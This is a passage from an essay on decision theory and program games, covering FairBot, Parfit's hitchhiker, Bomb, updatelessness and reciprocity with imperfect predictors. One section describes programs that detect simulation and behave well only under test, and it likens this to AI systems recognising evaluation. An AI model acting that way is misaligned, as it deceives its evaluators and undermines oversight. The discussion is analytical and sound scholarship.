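In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what the two programs would do, and around 95% wrongly guessed that they would defect. FairBot as defined above is not quite a real program, because it might search for a proof forever. Critch and colleagues use a version that stops after checking proofs up to a certain length, and they show that two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

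The same reasoning can also lead to defection. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates *unless* it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. It sounds more generous than FairBot, but two copies of it defect against each other, because the prediction of mutual defection fulfils itself. Against the FairBot-like program, it cooperates and gets exploited. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved this exploitation for the formal system they specify in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, answering a question Critch and colleagues had left open. The two programs are the same except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped, so they must act in opposite ways. Since FairBot can't cooperate with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

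FairBot cooperates even with programs that would have cooperated anyway, a weakness that Barasz and colleagues wanted to fix. Before it cooperates, their PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate. In this it resembles the payer that keeps its $1,000 when it meets a driver who rescues everybody.

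Oesterheld shows that his program and the proof-based ones all cooperate with one another, with one small adjustment to PrudentBot. This makes them more useful than if they cooperated only with programs of the same design. CliqueBot, however, defects against all of them.

Simulation and proof have different advantages for the driver. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a program that is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network, but one can still run it. A driver who insisted on a proof would leave behind some agents that would have paid. Critch and colleagues see a benefit in requiring proof, because it rewards designers for writing code that others can check.

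### What the folk theorem leaves open

Rubinstein and Tennenholtz each proved what game theorists call a folk theorem, a result that describes every payoff players can get in equilibrium. (The name comes from an older result about repeated games, which circulated before anyone published it.) Tennenholtz's version uses each player's *minimax* payoff. This is the payoff a player can still get by responding as well as possible when the others do their best to keep it low. Some program equilibrium produces a given set of payoffs exactly when two conditions hold:

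- The players could produce these payoffs by each choosing an act, possibly at random and independently of the others.
- Nobody gets less than their minimax payoff.

The proof uses programs like CliqueBot. Each player's program does its part if the other players submitted exactly the expected programs, and punishes any player who submitted something else.

In the rescue, both minimax payoffs are zero. The driver can leave the payer in the desert, and if the payer refuses to pay, the driver can stay away. The theorem therefore allows any combination of behaviour that leaves neither of them below zero on average. Suppose the payer pays with probability *x* when rescued, and the driver rescues it with probability *y*. The payer gets *y* × (1,000,000 – 1,000*x*) and the driver gets *y* × (1,000*x* – 500), so if she ever drives, *x* has to be at least one half. All of these are equilibrium outcomes:

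| Chance that the payer pays | Chance that the driver drives | Payer's average | Driver's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $999,000 | $500 |
| 75% | 100% | $999,250 | $250 |
| 50% | 100% | $999,500 | $0 |
| 100% | 50% | $499,500 | $250 |
| 0% | 0% | $0 | $0 |

The fourth row is silly, because the driver leaves half of all payers to die even though every one of them would have paid her. But it is still an equilibrium if the payer's program refuses to pay any driver whose program isn't the expected one, because then neither side can do better by changing only its own program.

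The bottom row is more worrying, because it needs no elaborate programs. If the payer always refuses and the driver never comes, neither can gain by switching. Duclaux and colleagues show that any pair of acts that is stable in the original game stays stable when programs play it. So the folk theorem shows that source code makes the rescue possible, but not that the rescue will happen. It also doesn't explain how the two designers would settle on the same equilibrium. If they could also bargain over the price, there would be many more equilibria.

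Duclaux and colleagues offer some evidence about which equilibria are likely. They ran experiments on the prisoner's dilemma in which more successful programs became more common over time. The more the programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation emerged. This is encouraging, but the result depends on the initial population of programs, which someone has to choose.

Cooper and colleagues asked how much of the folk theorem survives if programs can only simulate each other and can't compare texts. With more than two players, Oesterheld's program might never finish if ε is small, because simulating two opponents would make each of them simulate two more. Cooper and colleagues' improved version first draws a random number of rounds, then simulates all the players in the earlier rounds, giving them random numbers that make them act as if they were in those rounds. Every simulated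 program has fewer rounds left than the one that called it, so the process ends.

When all the programs can see the same random numbers, the improved version can support any possible average payoffs that give every player more than their minimax payoff. Without shared random numbers, it can't always do this, and Cooper and colleagues prove that no program based purely on simulation can.

The counterexample involves three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all of them cooperate, they get 10 each. If only one defects, that pirate gets 14 and the others get nothing. The only effective punishment is for both of the others to hire lawyers, which leaves everyone with 9. If only one of them hires a lawyer, it has no effect. But a pirate's program can defect at random, and the other two, each running separate simulations, won't always catch it at the same time. By defecting three quarters of the time,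 a pirate can average more than 10.6 pieces even if the others respond as well as they can, so full cooperation isn't stable.

The rescue doesn't have this problem, since the driver can punish a refuser by herself, simply by not coming.

### When looking costs $5

So far the driver could look at the code for free, and in most discussions of Parfit's hitchhiker she looks automatically. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) observe in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* that the literature on Newcomb's problem generally gives the predictor a fixed rule to follow. They ask what happens if the predictor is instead a player who must decide whether looking is worth the cost.

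Suppose that running the payer's code costs the driver $5. She can now leave, drive without running it, or run it and drive only if the payer will pay. Each cell lists the payer's total, then the driver's.

| | Payer's program pays | Payer's program refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Driver leaves | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |
| Driver drives without looking | $999,000, $500 | $1,000,000, –$500 |
| Driver looks first | $999,000, $495 | $0, –$5 |

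Neither always paying nor always looking is stable. If every payer's program paid, the driver would be wasting the $5 she spends on looking, so she would stop. A designer could then submit a program that refuses and gain $1,000 at no risk. If many designers did this, she would have to start looking again. But if she always looked, every program would pay, and she would be wasting her $5 again.

In the stable outcome with rescues, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its options. Let *r* be the probability that the payer's program refuses.

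- If the driver doesn't look, she makes $500 from a payer and loses $500 on a refuser. Her average is 500 – 1,000*r*.
- If she looks, she makes $500 from a payer, makes nothing from a refuser, and spends $5 either way. Her average is 500 – 500*r* – 5.

These are equal when 500*r* = 5, so *r* = 0.01. Looking saves her from a $500 loss in one case out of 100, which is worth $5. The payer therefore pays with probability 1 – 5/500 = 0.99.

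Let *s* be the probability that the driver looks at the program. A program that pays gets the ride every time and ends with $999,000. A program that refuses gets the ride only if she doesn't look, so it averages (1 – *s*) × $1,000,000. These are equal when *s* = 1,000/1,000,000 = 0.001, so paying does better on average if the driver looks at more than one program in a thousand.

The payer ends up with $999,000 on average, as before. The driver makes $490, which is $10 less than she would make if she could trust everyone.

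These odds make the correlation between paying and being rescued very weak. Payers always get the ride, and refusers get it 99.9% of the time. But with a rescue worth $1,000,000, that 0.1% difference is worth exactly the $1,000 price, so a designer would be indifferent between paying and refusing, as would an EDT payer still in the desert. Every designer would choose to pay if the correlation were any stronger, and none would if it were any weaker.

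In Kovařík and colleagues' own example, Alice is deciding whether to let a company's AI system manage her $100,000 in savings. If the company is honest, they each make $25,000. If it cheats, it takes $150,000, her savings plus the profit. She can spend $7,000 to have a programmer test the system first. In equilibrium, the company cheats 7% of the time and Alice runs the test five times out of six. She has to test much more often than the driver because the company gains six times as much by cheating as by being honest, whereas a payer gains only a tenth of a percent by refusing.

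Lowering the fee for looking would not make the driver look more often. How often she looks depends on what the payer stands to gain by refusing, and the fee doesn't affect that. A lower fee would instead make payers refuse less often. If it fell to $1, the payer would refuse only 0.2% of the time, and the driver would still look at one program in a thousand. If the fee rose above $250, the equilibrium with rescues would disappear, because so many payers would refuse that she would lose money on average.

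Any fee above zero also allows a worse equilibrium. If the driver expects nearly every program to refuse, it isn't worth $5 to look for the rare exception, so she stays away. Designers then gain nothing by submitting a program that pays. One remedy is to pay her to look. Even a cent on top of her costs would make her look every time, and then every designer would submit a program that pays. The traveller has no money to offer in the desert, but *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) suggests for similar cases that a player who wants to earn trust might also make its program easier to understand.

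That paper also relaxes an important assumption. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the driver learns exactly what the payer will do, even if the payer's program tosses a coin in town. She might instead learn only the odds. If looking is free and she drives whenever she expects to make money, a designer could submit a program that pays just over half the time. She would still drive, expecting a profit close to zero, and the payer would average almost $999,500.

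The driver could prevent this by submitting a program that rescues only those who are certain to pay. But she must then be willing to drive away from a payer that is 60% likely to pay, even though rescuing it would earn her $100 on average. She would be giving up money because of a policy she had adopted earlier, which is what people find puzzling about the payer.

Kovařík and colleagues are fairly optimistic about cases like the rescue. They prove that if lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, and simulation takes few enough resources, then being able to simulate creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides. In other cases, simulation can hurt both. In one of their examples, two people would do well in business together, but one of them could use simulation to learn the other's bank password. The other foresees this and declines. A payer might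 likewise worry that a driver who has its code could simulate it at a cash machine and learn its PIN.

### Has the game changed?

The game theorist Ken Binmore objects that letting players see each other's dispositions changes the game and does not solve the original one. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither player's choice influences the other's. If each player can see the other's disposition and respond to it, they are playing a different game. Cooperation may be rational in that game, but it doesn't follow that it is rational in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is worth 1 more whatever the other player does. Barasz and colleagues note that in the 1980s Binmore discussed games between machines that first exchange their code, and that he still rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational.

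People who work on program games can accept nearly all of this. Critch and colleagues distinguish the game the programs play from the higher-level game their designers play. Program equilibria are equilibria of the designers' game, and defecting is still the better act in the programs' game.

Binmore says that all of the benefit comes from what the other side can see, and Duclaux and colleagues make this precise. If both players can always swap their program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, the only outcomes that are stable without randomising are those already stable in the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. In the rescue, a driver who couldn't tell a payer from a refuser would stay away.

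But the objection does less damage to the rescue than to the prisoner's dilemma. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma doesn't include readable code, so adding it changes the game. The rescue has visible dispositions from the start, since Parfit's traveller couldn't hide a lie and the driver in the running example has the payer's source code. Removing that visibility would make the rescue a different game, and not a very interesting one, because the traveller would be left in the desert.

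Someone could extend Binmore's objection to the cash machine. Once the driver has finished looking, the rest of the story does look like the original game, in which refusing is the better act.

A game theorist can answer that no player is left to make a move in town. The designer made the move earlier by choosing the program, and the program now produces its output. If the payer could still overrule its program, the driver should have included that ability in what she ran.

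This seems right, but it answers a question about what designers should submit. The one-line program "in town, pay" is an excellent submission, yet it pays without having a reason to. A more sophisticated payer compares its options when it arrives, but someone who sides with Parfit can still say that if it concludes it should pay, it is making a useful mistake.

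## Whether the payment is judged before or after the rescue

Everyone in the dispute agrees that, when the driver reads the agent's source code, the agent is better off having a program that pays. They also agree that, once in town, the agent is better off refusing. They disagree about whether the earlier advantage still gives the agent any reason to pay when it reaches the cash machine.

### Choosing a plan and carrying it out

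People who think it does count often appeal to dynamic consistency, the principle that a plan it is rational to adopt should also be rational to carry out. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* makes this precise. A plan specifies what you do at each point where you have a choice. It is rationally *choosable* if you could rationally pick it from a list of all possible plans, sure that you would follow it. It is rationally *implementable* if you could rationally do what it prescribes at each point, once you got there. Dynamic consistency holds if the choosable plans and the implementable plans are the same.

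Here is how the main theories do in the rescue:

| How the payer decides | Plan it would choose in the desert | What it does in town | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, before the driver runs her simulation | Pay | Refuse | No |
| CDT, after she has run it | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |
| EDT | Pay | Refuse | No |
| Updateless, planning from before the simulation | Pay | Pay | Yes |

An updateless payer is consistent by design, because it never re-evaluates its plan. But consistency doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since the payer in the second row never changes its mind and still stays in the desert.

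Schwarz doesn't expect dynamic consistency to hold everywhere, and *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* considers only agents whose basic desires are stable and who learn nothing relevant about the world between their choices. If you plan a picnic and cancel it when it rains, you aren't being inconsistent in any worrying way. The payer learns that it got the ride, so the rescue case doesn't meet Schwarz's conditions.

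The payer learns oddly little from arriving in town, though. An EDT payer that expects to pay a 99% accurate driver is already almost sure of a ride. Yet arriving completely changes what it expects from refusing, while barely affecting what it expects from paying.

### When no news arrives

CDT can be inconsistent even when the agent learns nothing new. The philosopher Arif Ahmed showed this with a case called Newcomb Insurance, which Schwarz discusses at length. An agent faces Newcomb's problem with smaller sums. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. Before opening it, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right. Betting that the predictor was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that the predictor was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

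| Plan | She predicted one box | She predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet she was right | $125 | –$75 |
| Take one box, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet she was wrong | $175 | –$25 |

The agent trusts the predictor, so it will bet that she was right. Knowing this, a CDT agent that expects to take one box does so and gets $125. But whatever she predicted, the agent would have got $50 more by taking both boxes and betting that she was wrong. It carries out a plan that it could never rationally choose from the list. (An EDT agent has no such trouble here, since it would both choose and carry out the first plan.)

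Schwarz doesn't see this as a flaw in CDT. To get the extra $50, the agent would have to change both of its acts, but it controls only one at a time. If it changed just one, it would end up with less than $125. Like Hedden, he thinks you should treat your later acts as you would another person's. Evaluating whole plans assumes a kind of control that you don't have.

He then adds an option to decide how many boxes to take by tossing a fair coin, whose result the predictor can't foresee. The only plan a CDT agent can now rationally choose is to toss the coin and bet that she was wrong, which is worth $75 on average. An agent that makes its two choices separately can still take one box, bet that she was right, and get $125. Schwarz concludes that if you had the power to bind your later choices in this case, you shouldn't use it. In the rescue, the same power is worth $999,000. Its value therefore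 depends on how the predictor responds to people who have it.

This result assumes the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers. Sometimes each of several options is best on the supposition that you choose it. His version then requires you to take the one with the highest expected payoff, while a more permissive version allows any of them. Schwarz proves that on the permissive version every choosable plan is implementable, apart from some "bizarre" cases in which the agent can't tell what its later self would do. So CDT can satisfy half of dynamic consistency, but only if no relevant news arrives, and the payer does receive relevant news.

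### Paying after a coin has landed

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case where, unlike in the rescue, the payer gets nothing for its money. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. Your decision will have no other effects.

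Before the toss, a plan to pay has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 – ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a plan to refuse has an expected value of $0. After tails, paying only loses you $100. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, agents who follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse and updateless agents pay, but it is unclear what timeless decision theory recommends.

The mugging is harder than the rescue for a timeless agent because the agent's output doesn't affect how the coin lands. A timeless agent that has taken account of being in town may still pay the driver, since its arrival depends on its output. But once it has fully taken account of the coin landing tails, the $10,000 no longer affects its calculation, and only an agent that sets aside the news about the coin has a reason to pay.

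Suppose instead that Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Those who always pay end up with $9,900, and those who always refuse end up with nothing. The argument for refusing is as strong as before, because your prize depends on what you would have done in that other case, and paying now can't change that. But paying seems much more sensible here than in Nesov's version. Perhaps people object to the original less because the payment comes too late to do any good than because half of those who would pay end up worse off.

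### Bomb

Will MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a case where following the best advance plan is fatal. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and you will burn to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

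Agents who follow CDT or EDT take Right and lose $100. An FDT agent takes Left, because if its procedure outputs "Left", the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and did not put a bomb there. The policy of taking Left saves $100 in exchange for a one in a trillion trillion chance of death, so in advance you would prefer it unless you valued your life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. But you make the choice after seeing the bomb, when taking Left would kill you.

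The original case doesn't say what the simulated copy saw. One commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that if the copy saw an empty Left box, an updateless agent can take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb, so nobody needs to burn. If the copy saw a bomb, you might be the copy. The commenter thinks a purely selfish person would still take Right, since the copy is about to end whatever it chooses, while the original would burn by taking Left. An updateless agent can't be selfish in this way, because it ranks whole histories of the world, and nothing in them marks which person is "me". Schmied avoids these complications in his version, where the predictor forecasts what you would do on seeing a bomb and needn't simulate you.

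### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill objects that taking Left violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if you know for certain what situation you are in and what each act would get you, you should choose the act with the highest payoff. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy it. We use expected utilities to deal with uncertainty, and there is no uncertainty in this case.

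Paying the driver also violates Guaranteed Payoffs, since the payer, once in town, knows exactly what it would get from paying and from not paying. Anyone who rejects FDT because of Guaranteed Payoffs should therefore also refuse to pay the driver. Someone who is sure the payer should pay can instead use this violation as an argument against the principle.

Abram Demski, who researches updateless decision theory, replied to MacAskill in the comments that the objection is like complaining that a good gambling strategy sometimes loses. The odds are a trillion trillion to one that someone who would take Left does better than someone who would take Right. A person who sees the bomb is like a gambler who lost a bet at those odds.

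But a gambler who has lost can't get the stake back, while you can still take Right. The analogy shows that the policy was a good one to have, which MacAskill could accept, but not why you should stick to it when you could abandon it.

Demski also argues that a decision problem should include how agents get into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do across all the outcomes of that process. MacAskill's description includes the predictor's failure rate, so it also covers the vast majority of people who would take Left, who find no bomb there. If he had said only that Left is deadly and Right costs $100, a CDT agent would treat the problem the same way, but an FDT agent would take Right. This clearly explains what updateless agents are trying to achieve, but it won't persuade MacAskill, who thinks the other outcomes stop mattering once you know they didn't happen.

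*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by appealing to the subjunctive dependence between agent and predictor in Newcomb's problem. A critic could accept this argument when the box is closed and still ask why the dependence should outweigh a bomb the agent can see.

### Why the rescue is easier

At the moment of decision, these cases look alike, because following the best advance plan means accepting a certain loss. They differ in who ever reaches that moment. Suppose the predictor never errs:

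| Situation | People who would follow the advance plan | People who wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| In town with the driver | All of them get there, and each keeps $999,000 | None of them get there |
| Asked for $100 after tails | Half of them get there, and each loses $100 | Half of them get there, and each loses nothing |
| Looking at a bomb in Left | None of them get there | All of them get there, and each loses $100 |

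A refuser can be in town with $1,000,000 only if the driver makes a mistake. In Bomb, a mistake does harm instead, because someone who would take Left faces the bomb only if the predictor is wrong. In the mugging, half of those who would pay lose money even if Omega never makes a mistake.

This does make paying the driver easier to defend. A payer in town is in the situation the plan was for, and the plan has worked. Someone who would take Left and sees a bomb is in the one situation where the plan went wrong. Gauthier's test for assurances separates the cases in the same way, by whether someone is better off than if they had never adopted the plan. The payer in town is better off, but someone who hands Omega $100, or burns, is worse off. By that test, you should pay the driver, refuse Omega and take Right.

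So you can defend paying for a rescue without having to say that you should burn to death in Bomb. But anyone who holds this middle position gives up an average of $4,950 when Omega tosses its coin, and pays $100 in nearly every case like Bomb.

Even if the driver is perfect and nobody ever gets the extra $1,000, a causal theorist can say that there is something to gain by refusing, because the payer would have $1,000,000 if it refused. This can be true even if the payer is certain not to refuse, just as I can be sure that I won't throw my wallet in a river and still know what would happen if I did. And if the driver can make mistakes, a few refusers do reach town and keep the money.

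### The cost of not updating

An updateless agent uses new information whenever its policy calls for it, but doesn't use that information to re-evaluate the policy. MacAskill imagines someone who used to think they preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. He suggests that an agent who judges its choice by its earlier beliefs would have to order avocado. Demski replies that the best policy by those earlier beliefs is to order whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer.

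This can still lose the payer money, because its earlier beliefs may have been wrong or incomplete. Suppose its policy is to pay whoever brings it to town, and it then discovers that this driver works for a charity that rescues everybody. If it had thought of this possibility in the desert, it would have planned to keep its money in that case, but otherwise it gives away $1,000 for nothing.

Some researchers who study updatelessness think there is a fundamental trade-off between using what an agent learns and doing well in bargains like this one. Suppose that instead of tossing a coin, Omega looks up whether some distant digit of π is odd or even. Knowing the digit might be useful for many things, but an agent that lets this knowledge affect all its decisions will refuse to pay when the digit goes against it. Omega foresees this, so the agent wouldn't have won the prize if the digit had gone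 the other way. If the agent knew exactly which situations lay ahead, it could use the digit in a maths quiz and disregard it when dealing with Omega, but usually it doesn't know. It also can't learn everything first and then decide which facts to disregard, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned.

Defenders of updatelessness reply that an agent never has to avoid information, because it can always respond as its earlier self would have wanted. This works for possibilities the earlier self considered, but no earlier self has considered every possibility.

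Updateless agents can also be dangerous to each other. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who commits to going straight before learning anything about the other may scare them into swerving. If both drivers commit to going straight, they crash. A driver who waits to see what the other does sometimes has to give way, but survives.

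In the rescue, not updating means setting aside only one fact, that the payer is already in town, and the payer could foresee that fact from the desert. The payer also once knew the terms of the bargain without knowing whether it would get the ride. In Nesov's story the payer is never in that position, because Omega explains the offer only after the coin has landed. To pay, it has to reason from a point of view it never had, in which it knows how Omega works but not how the coin fell. It's not obvious why the payer should act on that point of view. If the bet were about the first digit of π, most people would presumably refuse to pretend they didn't know it.

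### Is the dispute about the word "right"?

Like Carlsmith, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and one of Barasz's co-authors on FairBot, thinks much of the dispute is verbal. Schmied quotes him as calling it a "semantic disagreement" about what decision theory is for and what concepts like "right" mean. Christiano argues that the two sides largely agree about how to build an agent. Causal decision theorists wouldn't recommend building an AI system that follows causal decision theory, because that would have bad consequences. But they would say that the system they do recommend sometimes acts wrongly.

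MacAskill's own proposal fits this description well. He suggests using CDT to evaluate everything that can be better or worse, including acts, dispositions and rules. Applied to the rescue, this agrees with Parfit's view that the payer should be disposed to pay but paying is a mistake. In a comment on Schmied's essay, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran says that CDT and FDT are both right but answer different questions, CDT about acts and FDT about decision-making algorithms. He compares this to the conflict in ethics between judging each act by its consequences and judging the rules people follow.

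A useful way to test whether a dispute is verbal is to ban the disputed word and see what disagreement is left. Without "right" and "rational", a causal theorist and an updateless theorist can still say what they would do:

| Question | Causal theorist | Updateless theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Which program should you submit before the driver runs it? | One that pays | One that pays |
| The driver predicted at eleven what you would install at noon. What do you install? | One that refuses | One that pays |
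| You are in town and the choice is still open. What do you do? | Refuse | Pay |
| Omega asks for $100 after tails, without warning. What do you do? | Refuse | Pay |

Christiano is right about the first row, which covers the question that matters most to someone designing an agent for future bargains. But the other rows describe different behaviour. In the second row, the two theorists disagree even about what to build. And someone who sees a bomb and never committed to anything still has to take one of the boxes, whatever we call the choice.

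The agreement about design is limited. MacAskill thinks the best procedure to program into an AI system would be far messier than CDT, EDT or FDT, and would depend on facts about the world and on how much computing power the system has. He points out that if people burned followers of FDT at the stake, you would want your child to follow a different theory.

Demski and MacAskill also disagree about what a theory of choice should be like. Demski observes that CDT and EDT agents, if asked which procedure to use for later problems, would often choose FDT over their own, while an FDT agent would choose FDT. He counts this against CDT and EDT because he thinks the best procedures should lead to the best acts. MacAskill sees nothing wrong with the best procedure sometimes leading to acts that aren't the best. In chess, for example, you win by checkmating your opponent, but you play better by following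 rules of thumb such as not bringing your queen out too early.

If someone specifies which bargains an agent will face, how likely each one is and when each prediction happens, they can calculate which program earns the most. Calculation can't settle whether to pay once in town, because both sides already agree about all the totals. To settle that, someone would have to derive either Guaranteed Payoffs or dynamic consistency from premises that the other side accepts, or find a case so damaging that people give up one of the principles. MacAskill meant Bomb to be such a case, but Demski is willing to take Left. Causal theorists have known about the travellers left in the desert for decades, and most of them still wouldn't pay.

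## Whether the counterpart reads the disposition or only its appearance

The arguments for paying assume that the driver's forecast tracks what the agent will actually do. If she responds only to appearances, such as a sincere-sounding promise or a program that behaves well under test, a disposition to pay may bring no benefit. A CDT or EDT agent already in town will refuse to pay however accurate she is, but her accuracy matters to an updateless agent and to any designer choosing which program to submit.

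### How accurate the driver has to be

Let *V* be the value of the rescue, *c* the price, and *p* the probability that the driver predicts correctly, whether the traveller is a payer or a refuser. Suppose for now that she rescues exactly those she expects to pay. The two policies are then worth:

- **Paying:** *p* × (*V* – *c*)
- **Refusing:** (1 – *p*) × *V*

Paying is better when *p* is greater than *V*/(2*V* – *c*). In the running example that is 1,000,000/1,999,000, or 0.50025. A coin toss would be right half the time, so the driver needs to make only one more correct prediction in every 4,000 than a coin toss would.

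This formula applies when she misreads payers and refusers equally often. More generally, let *a* be the chance that she rescues a payer and *b* the chance that she rescues a refuser. Paying is better when *b*/*a* is less than 1 – *c*/*V*, which is 0.999 here. A very timid driver might rescue only 2% of payers and 1% of refusers. She would misread nearly every payer, but a payer would still expect $19,980 and a refuser only $10,000.

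### Why the driver needs a better forecast than the payer does

The driver gains $500 if the traveller pays and loses $500 if not, so she should drive only if the chance of payment is above 500/1,000. That chance depends on her accuracy and also on the base rate, meaning the share of travellers who are payers. Suppose she meets 1,000 travellers and is right about 90% of each kind:

| Payers among 1,000 travellers | Payers she expects to pay | Refusers she expects to pay | Chance that someone she expects to pay will pay | Her average profit per trip |
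|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 0.90 | $400 |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 0.69 | $192 |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 0.50 | $0 |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 0.32 | –$179 |

In the bottom row she does best to leave everyone in the desert, including the 45 payers she read correctly. She leaves those 45 because they look the same to her as 95 refusers, not because of any fault in their dispositions.

A disposition to pay also gives no advantage when payers are common enough. If 950 of the 1,000 would pay, then even the group she expects to refuse contains 95 payers and 45 refusers, so she should drive them too, and everyone gets a ride.

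Her forecast therefore affects what she does only if the base rate lies between 1 – *p* and *p*. If the forecast is 90% accurate, that range is 10% to 90%. At the payer's threshold of 0.50025, it is only 49.975% to 50.025%. So a payer should care about a forecast barely better than a coin toss, but hardly any driver would act on one.

A second forecast can help if its errors are independent of the first's. When 5% of travellers are payers and each forecast is 90% accurate, the chance of payment is 0.32 after one forecast of payment and 0.81 after two. But if the same flaw causes both errors, the second forecast adds no information.

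### How a simulation can mislead

Running a copy of the payer's code avoids these problems only if the copy's output matches what the payer does in town. That requires the same program, the same input and the same random numbers in both cases.

A program might check for signs that it is in a simulation, output "pay" if it finds any, and otherwise refuse. A driver might find this branch by reading the code, but not by only running it. Duclaux and colleagues discuss this problem for black-box tests, in which the tester sees how a program behaves on certain inputs but can't read its code. A designer can change what the program does on every other input without the tester noticing, so such tests deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish a test from real use. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to the concern that AI systems might recognise when someone is evaluating them.

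In the rescue, this trick is hardly worth trying. If it works with probability *u* and otherwise leaves the payer in the desert, it is worth *u* × $1,000,000, while an honest program gets $999,000 for certain, so the trick has to work more than 99.9% of the time to do better. It becomes much more tempting when the price is a large part of the benefit. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes a similar evolutionary arms race between reading other people's intentions and faking one's own. It cites the economist Robert Frank's argument that evolution will favor more effort on scrutiny when cheats do more damage, and suggests that the effort put into faking may likewise grow with the gains from cheating.

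Randomness causes a different kind of error. Suppose a program pays 40% of the time, using random numbers that the driver can't predict. A single run outputs "pay" 40% of the time, and a driver who trusts that output loses an average of $100. If she runs the program five times and requires "pay" every time, the program passes about 1% of the time. But a program that pays 90% of the time fails this test 41% of the time, even though rescuing it would earn her $400 on average.

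The program can also change after the driver examines it. Its owner might install an update on the way to town, or the program might learn something that alters how it decides. To rely on her simulation, the driver needs some assurance that nobody will alter the code before the program reaches the cash machine, and she can't get that from the code alone if someone else holds the password.

Finally, she might run the right program on the wrong input. Suppose the payer's policy is to pay only if it couldn't have got home for free, and her simulation omits a sign in town that advertises free rescues. The copy pays, but the real payer sees the sign and refuses, though nobody tried to deceive her. The mistake can also hurt the payer. If she leaves out a promise that its program would have remembered and kept, the copy might refuse even though the payer would have paid.

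### Reciprocity with a weak predictor

Christiano distinguishes three reasons to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The first is kindness, where you care about the other player. The second is correlation, where your decision correlates with theirs because you think alike. The third is reciprocity, where your decision correlates with their *belief* about your decision, and they might cooperate only with people they expect to cooperate. Reciprocity matters most in the rescue, since the driver doesn't have to think like the payer.

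In his example, two distant civilisations meet once through a wormhole, and each sends one player. A player who cooperates takes a 1% risk of dying, while a player who defects imposes a 2% risk of death on the other. *K* is how much you value the other player's survival compared with your own. *C* is how much more likely they are to cooperate if you do because the two of you are alike, and *R* is how much more likely they are to cooperate if you do because they predict your choice. An agent who counts these correlations should cooperate when *K* + *C* + *R* is above 0.5, because cooperating raises your risk of death by 1 percentage point and their cooperation lowers it by 2.

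If the other player always acts on a prediction that is right with probability *p*, then *R* is 2*p* – 1. Reciprocity alone is then enough only if *p* is above 75%. In the rescue, *R* has to be only about 0.0005, because the ride is worth much more than the price. Christiano doubts that people today can read each other well enough for reciprocity alone to be much of a motive in the true prisoner's dilemma.

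He argues, however, that the three reasons together can make a strong case for cooperating even with a weak predictor. If the other player can't tell you apart from many similar people, your cooperation makes them expect slightly more cooperation from everyone in that group. You benefit less, but all the others benefit too.

In the rescue case, suppose 10,000 travellers look alike to the driver. She knows what share of them pay and gives each one a ride with that probability. (A driver who cared only about profit would respond less smoothly.) If half pay, each has a 50% chance of a ride, and one more payer raises everyone's chance by 0.01 percentage points.

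- **A selfish traveller** gains about $100 from the extra chance of a ride. A policy of paying costs about $500 on average, because there is a 50% chance of having to pay $1,000. The traveller should refuse.
- **An impartial traveller** counts the extra chance for all 10,000 people, which adds up to one more rescue, worth $1,000,000. This traveller should pay.

With these numbers, a selfish traveller would want to pay only if the group had fewer than about 2,000 members.

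The other travellers' decisions may also correlate with yours, in which case they share the costs of paying as well as the benefits. For the wormhole game, Christiano compares 2% × E[*C*] × E[*K*] with 1% × E[*C* × *K*]. E is the average over everyone who looks like you to the other player, *C* is now how strongly each of their decisions correlates with yours, and *K* is how much you care about each of them. You should cooperate if the first is larger, assuming the other player fully reciprocates.

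If you care about everyone in the group equally, *K* cancels out and cooperating is better as long as the correlation is above zero. If you care only about yourself and nobody else's decision correlates with yours, all three averages are 1/*n* in a group of *n* people, and you should defect in any group of more than two. So it matters a lot whether the people who decide as you do are also the people you care about.

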